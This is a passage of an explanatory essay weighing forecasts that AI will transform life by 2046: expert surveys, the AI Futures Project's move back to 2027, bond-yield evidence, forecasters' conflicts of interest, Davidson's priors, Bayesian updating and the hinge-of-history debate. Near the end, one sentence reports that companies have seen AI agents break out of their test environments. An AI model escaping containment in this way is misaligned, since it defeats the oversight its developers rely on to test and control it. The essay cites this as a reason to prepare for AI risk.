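La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) sets Christiano's coin flip beside the 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years that he gave in September. The coin flip applies only if companies make no effort to slow down, and he hopes the real risk is much lower, so the two figures don't show that his estimate more than tripled in two months. He also says that the last few months have been extremely alarming, and that any number is a subjective opinion because he has no model or comparable past events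 to work from.

Newspapers have also merged Hinton's view with Christiano's. Freedom Bunker's *“That’s Terrifying”* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying he had been telling people that machines might become smarter than them within ten years, and that Christiano's talk of the next eighteen months terrified him. Hinton was reacting to Christiano's forecast and gave no new date of his own. In December 2024, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

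### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The survey of AI researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 as the date when they could take over every occupation. Machines that could do every task could also take over every occupation, so the second date can't be long after the first. The word "occupation" probably made respondents picture real jobs, with their awkward details. The answers also changed between surveys. A similar one in 2022 had given 2060 for the first question, so the date moved 13 years closer in about a year.

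Metaculus forecasters expect general AI about four years later under a harder definition. Weakly general AI has to pass one kind of Turing test, do well on school mathematics and a language test, and learn an old video game. The harder definition also requires the system to pass a long Turing test with hostile questioners and assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics can delay a system that meets it.

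The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, or half of 80%. Treating 2050 as the panel's even-odds date for AGI therefore overstates the experts' confidence.

But definitions can't explain the widest gap in the table. Top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat a very good professional, yet the AI Futures Project expects its harder milestone about twenty years sooner. Timing explains part of the gap, because the panel answered six months earlier. But Lifland's own median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic, and an equal shift would bring the panel's forecast forward only to 2047.

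Forecasters still disagree about how the world changes. Fisher and Severini argue that beliefs about history, such as whether a trend in technology normally continues or levels off, divide them more than technical facts do. This explains disagreements over forecasts for 2050 well, but it works less well for 2027, where the two sides disagree about measurable things, such as how much AI now speeds up research in a particular company.

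### How the forecast returned to 2027

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier again. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the group judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in *AI 2027* and expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved forecasts earlier for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep rather than its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the forecasts only slightly in August. The large shift came in November, five days after METR's report.

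Lifland and colleagues take from that report that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

- If the quality of AI's research judgement keeps rising in a straight line at its recent pace, the date is July or September 2027.
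- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Running their old model and keeping only the simulated histories that contain a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gives February 2027. The date is later if the histories must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

The methods agree fairly well, but nearly all of them extend the same few months of data from one company. The filtered model may also be unreliable, because a model that gave a 4% chance to something that happened may be wrong. If it is, the few simulations that matched are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model but couldn't settle on one. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

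Other people who take the danger seriously are less sure. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but the result depends on whether the acceleration compounds.

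Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since released richer data than METR could publish about Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. A forecast for the whole industry therefore shouldn't rest on Anthropic alone.

### What interest rates imply

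Unlike people answering surveys, investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish drew on this in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), arguing that interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction soon. The title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

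The reason is that both prospects make saving less attractive. Someone who expects to be a hundred times richer in twenty years has little need to save for that time, and would like to borrow now. Someone who expects to be dead has no use for savings either. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, interest rates rise. A standard equation expresses this:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, no risk of extinction, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

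Chow and his co-authors found that, across countries, higher interest rates had tended to accompany faster growth. But rates were low when they wrote, with thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paying about 1.5% a year. They concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within about thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly.

The test is weaker if investors think such an outcome is only possible. If a bond pays $100 in twenty years and buyers see a 50% chance of extinction before then, they will pay only about half as much for it, which raises its yield by 3.5 percentage points a year. A 50% chance of explosive growth has almost the same effect, because $100 would mean very little to someone 190 times richer. But a 10% chance of either raises the yield by only half a point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. Low rates therefore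 suggest that investors do not confidently expect a singularity, but they are little help in judging whether investors see a one-in-ten chance of one.

By 2025 the same kind of bond paid about 2.5%. If AI explained the whole rise, the equation would imply roughly a one-in-four chance within thirty years. Large government deficits and central-bank policy are likelier causes, and such bonds paid about 4% in 2000, when no one attributed their yields to superintelligence. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct effect by studying bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors came to think explosive growth or extinction less likely.

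This approach is open to several objections. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes interest rates down. People who hope to buy a treatment for ageing in 2045 might also save more, since money would be worth more to them then than now. If a few owners received nearly all the gains, most savers wouldn't expect to get richer. Investors who bet on extinction can't collect if they are right, although they could profit earlier if other investors came to agree with them.

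Markets can also be wrong. Few investors have studied AI closely, and bond prices in January 2020 barely reflected the coming pandemic. Still, anyone sure of explosive growth by the 2030s believes that a very large and competitive market has mispriced its safest asset, and should be able to explain why.

### Who gains from a forecast

Companies that build AI need enormous investment, and short timelines help them attract it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, made this point in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calling stories like *AI 2027* practically "marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", in Amodei's sense, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic seemed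 to be the only AI company with an official date, and doubts that the date is right. But these companies also see new systems first, and by Todd's count their leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

People who warn about AI have interests too. Their organisations depend on donors and recruits who think the danger is urgent. 80,000 Hours, a charity that Todd co-founded, carries Christiano's lectures on a page that urges readers to change careers. The investor Marc Andreessen says some executives who warn of danger want regulation that would keep out new competitors. He profits when AI companies grow freely, so he has an interest in making that accusation.

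The forecasters' close social ties are a more serious problem than greed. Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Christiano are married, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends or family at AI companies. One co-author of METR's Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined it. Under its new rules, METR would remove someone in that position from a project. Cotra also thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and all three base their latest forecasts largely on the same report, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

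Surveys have a different selection problem. AI researchers were probably more hopeful about the field than other scientists when they entered it, and those who care most about the future may be more likely to respond. Nobody knows how far this shifts the median forecast. Working in the field could also make researchers less hopeful, because they see daily how often their systems fail.

Sceptics can build a reputation on being the calm voice, and they rarely suffer for being late to change their minds. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Marcus dismissed a forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy". In November that year Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, a clear claim that can be checked when the term ends in January 2029. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues can be checked even sooner, at the end of 2027, but it holds only if nobody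 deliberately slows AI down, and they are asking companies to slow it down.

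## How to weigh the case for and against

Until such dates pass, a reader has to combine very different kinds of evidence: two centuries of growth figures, equations with uncertain numbers, tests of AI, trials in mice, and the opinions of people who may gain from being believed. Probability theory's rules for combining evidence show which numbers matter most and where tempting shortcuts go wrong, though they can't supply the numbers.

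### Which past cases count as similar

The outside view starts from how often similar things have happened, so the estimate depends on what counts as similar. Judging by earlier predictions of thinking machines, 2046 looks too early. Comparisons with electricity and computers suggest that AI will matter a great deal but leave growth near 2% a year. Based on the farming and industrial revolutions, the chance of a new growth mode is about 0.4% or 12.5% per generation, depending on how one counts.

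It is fairer to choose several groups of past cases before working out what each implies, because it is easy to pick the comparison that suits a conclusion one already holds. The spread of answers can then serve as a measure of ignorance. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this method for AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then worked out what chance of success that person should expect.

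The simplest answer uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of N days. His rule gives (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), as if we had seen one extra day with a sunrise and one without. Applied to 64 years without AGI, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten, and ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast.

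Davidson therefore starts from a much lower chance. If the chance in the first year was 1 in N, and n years have passed without success, then in the version he mostly uses

chance of success within the next m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

He estimates N from four groups of past cases. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for the twenty years from 2027 to 2046, which follow seventy years without AGI.

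| Past cases | Chance in the first year | AGI by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 5% to 14% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 9% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists are now trying to build | At most 1 in 100 | At most 11% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 8% |

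Davidson considers serious scientific fields the most relevant group for comparison with AGI. His list has eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he lowers his cautious estimate to account for failures missing from the list. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he thinks they resemble AGI the least. Outside views often have this problem, because events common enough to provide good data are seldom much like a singularity.

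The formula also shows that past failure is weak evidence against AGI. With N at 300, seventy years without success lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The failures alone can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2046 below 1%. That estimate also requires believing that, even in 1956, the task looked likely to take a couple of thousand years.

Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises when he counts effort instead of years. His central figure is 4% if each calendar year counts as one attempt, 8% if he counts researchers' working years, and 15% if he counts computing power. The numbers of researchers and chips were increasing so fast that the next decade would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Weighing these versions together, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

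One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's visual guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless because a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson argues that nobody has to take the trials literally. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 means that AGI had even odds of arriving within 299 years of 1956, a claim readers can judge directly.

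A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests a more revealing test: applying the same reasoning to longevity escape velocity. If serious work on ageing began in about 2000 and had the same first-year chance of success, 1 in 300, the formula gives escape velocity a 6% chance by 2046, slightly more than AGI. The method gives the two similar odds because it deliberately ignores how close anyone is to either goal. AI systems now write most of the code at one leading laboratory, while no drug has been shown to slow human ageing. In 2021 Davidson thought that ignoring this kind of evidence made his near-term estimates too high, since AI was then far from AGI, but after five years of rapid progress it probably makes them too low.

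### Multiplying the four steps

The inside view breaks the claim into four steps, all of which have to happen by 2046 for the claim to be true. The table gives two sets of illustrative probabilities for these steps, one for a doubter and one for a believer. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all research | 0.5 | 0.9 |
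| This speeds up AI's own improvement | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The speed-up spreads to science and the economy | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It reaches bodies, minds and daily life | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All four | about 1% | about 26% |

The two disagree by at most a factor of three on any single step, but these differences multiply to a factor of nearly thirty on the whole claim. Several moderate disagreements can therefore look like total disagreement.

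The most damaging mistake is to treat the steps as independent. In this chain, AI can transform bodies and minds by 2046 only if the other three steps also happen, so the believer's 26% for that step already includes her doubts about the others. Her estimates for the four steps, taken separately, would be 90%, 63%, 44% and 26%. If she multiplied these, she would get less than 7%, because her doubt about the first step would count four times. The doubter, making the same mistake, would get about 1 in 33,000 instead of 1 in 110.

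Splitting an argument into more steps also makes any claim look less likely. Four steps at 80% each give 41%, while eight give 17%. Splitting a step in two leaves the overall estimate unchanged only if the two new probabilities multiply to the original one, so an 80% step becomes two steps of about 89% each. People who list many obstacles tend to forget this and give every step a cautious-sounding 80%.

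Giving each step a single probability also hides the effect of timing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will do nearly all research before 2035, and a 40% chance that it will first do so between 2035 and 2046. She gives the other three steps together a 40% chance if the first comes early, but only 2% if it comes late. Her estimate for all four steps is then about 13%, nearly all of it from the early case. If 2035 arrived without the first step, she should cut that estimate to about 1%, even though she might still expect AI to take over research eventually.

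The chain describes only one way for life to change. A catastrophe could follow the first two steps without any speed-up in medicine. If the doubter thinks those two steps would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, the overall chance by this route is 1.5%, higher than the 1% he gives the full claim. A designed plague might not need even the first step. If being surpassed as thinkers counts as a transformation by itself, the first step is enough, and the doubter's answer rises from 1% to 50%. People should therefore agree on what "transform" means before they compare probabilities.

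### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a probability. Suppose a reader gives the claim a 10% chance, then sees evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, say 60% versus 20%. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the claim is true in 100 and false in 900. The evidence appears in 60 of the true worlds and 180 of the false ones. The claim is true in 60 of the 240 worlds where the evidence appears, so the reader should now give it a 25% chance.

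A factor of three is modest. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) gives about that figure for a randomised trial that only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Evidence that would have appeared anyway has a factor of one and should not change our estimate. AI companies looking for investors would probably predict rapid progress whether or not it was coming, so their predictions alone are weak evidence. Measurements that could have gone either way are stronger evidence.

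It is easy to count the same evidence several times. Three independent reports that each triple the odds would raise a probability of 10% to 75%. If all three rely on one laboratory's data, the probability should rise only to about 25%. The forecasts that moved to 2027 after METR's study of Anthropic are close to this second case.

Evidence about one step should also change only the estimate for that step. Suppose AI-written proofs in mathematics favour the first step by three to one. The doubter's estimate for that step rises from 50% to 75%, which raises his estimate for the whole claim from 0.9% to 1.35%. Even complete certainty about the first step could only double his estimate for the whole claim. Someone who triples the odds of living to 150 after each impressive AI result is mistakenly applying evidence for one step to the whole claim.

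Undramatic evidence should count in the same way as dramatic evidence. If another year of 3% growth and slow gains in life expectancy were a third as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, a probability of 25% would fall back to 10%. In practice, one ordinary year is much weaker evidence than that, because even people who believe the claim expect several more of them.

Bayes' rule can also combine the outside view with the inside view. To reach even odds, a reader who starts with a 5% chance of AGI by 2046 needs evidence that is 19 times more likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't. AI that completes programming tasks which take a person sixteen hours would be surprising if AGI were still centuries away, so a factor of that size seems reasonable for the first step, the arrival of AGI. The same results are much weaker evidence about how fast hospitals, factories or human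 cells will change.

### The resemblance to religious prophecy

Some critics distrust the claim because it resembles religious belief. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the parallels: all-knowing beings, radical change on a "latter day", and immortality for people who leave their present bodies behind. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has argued that Moravec and Kurzweil borrow the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation (recounted in Geraci and Robinson). Singler finds religious themes even in communities that are openly atheist and look down on religion.

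The singularity's resemblance to religious prophecy is a reason to discount enthusiasm for it. People have long been drawn to stories in which death ends and a chosen generation sees it happen. Many would probably believe in a singularity even if none were coming, so the number of believers is poor evidence. But the resemblance can't show that the claim is false. Nuclear war also resembles the fire in Revelation, and nuclear weapons are real. The objection also applies to some arguments less than others. Jones's growth equation, for example, has nothing to do with eternal life and can give a slow result as easily as a fast one. Doubters also have comforting stories, in which life goes on much as before.

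A harsher version of the charge is that belief in the singularity is fideism, or faith without adequate support from proof or observation. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is certain of a date, but a much weaker one of someone who gives the claim a 10% chance, because no forecast about technology can be proved in advance and a modest probability needs only modest support. A better test of faith is whether a person says beforehand what would change their mind, and then changes it if that happens. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later when progress was slow and earlier when it sped up, and explained why both times. Their willingness to revise counts against the charge of faith, though it doesn't show that their dates are right.

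### Whether this could be the most important time in history

Some versions of the claim imply that people alive today will settle the fate of everyone who comes after them. If superintelligence arrives within decades, and its owners or the machine itself can fix their values permanently, nothing anyone does later will matter as much. MacAskill thinks this is too improbable to accept on present evidence.

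He considers how likely we are to be among the million most influential people ever, where influence means how much good someone can expect to do by using a given amount of money or effort directly. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, our chance is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that second figure to one in ten would take evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about ten million, equivalent to about fifteen independent trials that each triple the odds, but the evidence he saw consisted of informal arguments.

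Low odds alone don't disprove the belief that we live at the decisive moment, because unlikely things happen constantly. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we don't doubt the order we see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief is suspicious in the same way, because faulty reasoning would easily explain it. People pay more attention to what is happening around them than to the distant past or the future. He quotes Li Si, who said "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages" more than two thousand years ago, when he urged the ruler of Qin to conquer rival Chinese states.

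In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that these tiny odds come from assuming a vast future. People usually call our time decisive because they think humanity might not survive it, in which case there may be few people to come. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. Then the chance that a given person alive today is among the million most influential people, present or future, is at least 10% of 1 in 7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion, and ordinary evidence could overcome odds of that size.

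The average of 1/N, where N is the number of people, differs from 1 divided by the average of N. If the future holds either one person or a thousand, with equal odds, the average number is about 500, but the chance of being the most important person is about one in two rather than one in 500, because half the time there is nobody else.

Mogensen's earlier paper, *Doomsday rings twice* (2020), examines an opposing argument. If we seem to be at a decisive moment but are unlikely to be among the most important people ever, perhaps we should conclude that humanity won't last long enough to produce many other people. The alternative is to become much less confident that anyone today can affect the distant future.

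MacAskill also argues from history that later people will have more influence than we do. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it. Likewise, our successors will probably know more than we do. Mogensen objects that the argument relies on an unclear distinction between spending and investing, since MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as an investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. Another difficulty is that wiser successors can use what we leave them only if humanity survives and still has choices to make.

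MacAskill himself considers the speed of economic growth the best evidence that our time is unusual. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that another 8,200 years of 2% annual growth would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth must therefore stop, collapse, or speed up and reach its limits sooner. Some readers objected that people can create more value without using more material, which Karnofsky addresses in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. But an economy that escaped the limit that way would also be unlike anything people have known.

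By this estimate, growth can be as fast as today's for at most about 82 centuries, which makes ours rare among all the centuries there may ever be. MacAskill accepts that if the most influential time has even a 10% chance of falling in such a period, we have at least a 10% chance of living in the same 10,000-year period of rapid growth. He objects that this doesn't single out our lifetimes. If the 10% is spread evenly over 8,200 years, any particular twenty years has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including the most influential time.

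Karnofsky's argument has the same weakness when used as evidence about 2046. It shows that present growth is temporary, but twenty more years would use up only a quarter of one percent of the time it allows for that growth. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still expect 2% growth until 2046.

Most of this dispute doesn't affect the singularity claim itself. A treatment that let people live to 150 would transform human life without determining what happens in a million years. MacAskill's argument applies to predictions that AI will soon determine the whole future, and it is a good reason to ask for much stronger evidence for them than a plausible story.

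### Acting on a small probability

A person can doubt the claim and still think it is worth preparing for. Müller argues that someone who finds the singularity very unlikely could still be wrong, and that the possible effects are large enough to justify discussing it. People reason the same way when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

Suppose governments could cut the risk of human extinction from 1% to 0.9% by spending $200 billion over twenty years. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average, at $25,000 each. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If the original risk were one in 10,000 and the money still removed a tenth of it, each life would cost $2.5 million, which is still worth paying. At one in a million, each life would cost $250 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere.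 The weakest assumption is that the spending would remove a tenth of the risk, since money spent on the wrong precautions would remove none.

One objection is that this reasoning would justify acting on any wild claim if the stakes were high enough. A stranger might demand five dollars and threaten otherwise to kill a trillion trillion people by magic. Even if the chance of the threat being real were one in a million trillion, paying would save a million lives on average. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and MacAskill acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of how to value tiny chances of enormous outcomes.

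Two precautions remove most of the problem in practice. One is to count only people who are alive now or soon will be, so that trillions of imaginary people can't outweigh everything else. The other is to require evidence for the probability that doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. The stranger offers no such evidence, and refusing to pay him is as likely to save lives as to end them. The case for preparing for dangerous AI satisfies both precautions, because the calculation above counts only the living and companies have already reported AI agents that broke out of their test environments. These precautions don't establish the exact probability, but the decision is the same at 1% and at one in 10,000.

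Some choices make sense in nearly every scenario:

- Independent measurement of how fast AI is improving would warn of an explosion, and would reassure people if none were under way.
- Better air filtration and faster vaccine production would help against a designed plague and against ordinary flu.
- A reliable blood test for the speed of ageing would shorten trials whether AI or people designed the drugs.
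- Unemployment support that doesn't depend on the cause would help workers displaced by AI and those who lose their jobs in a normal recession.

The same approach works for private decisions. A woman of 40 might consider giving up her pension savings because she expects machines to make everyone rich soon. Even if she accepts the believer's 26% probability of a singularity, she has a 74% chance of growing old in a world where she needs the money. If she saves and the singularity comes, she will have missed only some holidays she could have taken.

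Slowing AI down is harder to weigh because its value depends on the scenario. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of producing treatments that would save 20 million lives a year. Each year of delay then means two million more deaths on average. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it saves eight million lives on average and is clearly worthwhile, but if it lowers the risk by only 0.01 points, it saves 800,000 and does more harm than good. Nobody can currently measure the risk precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.
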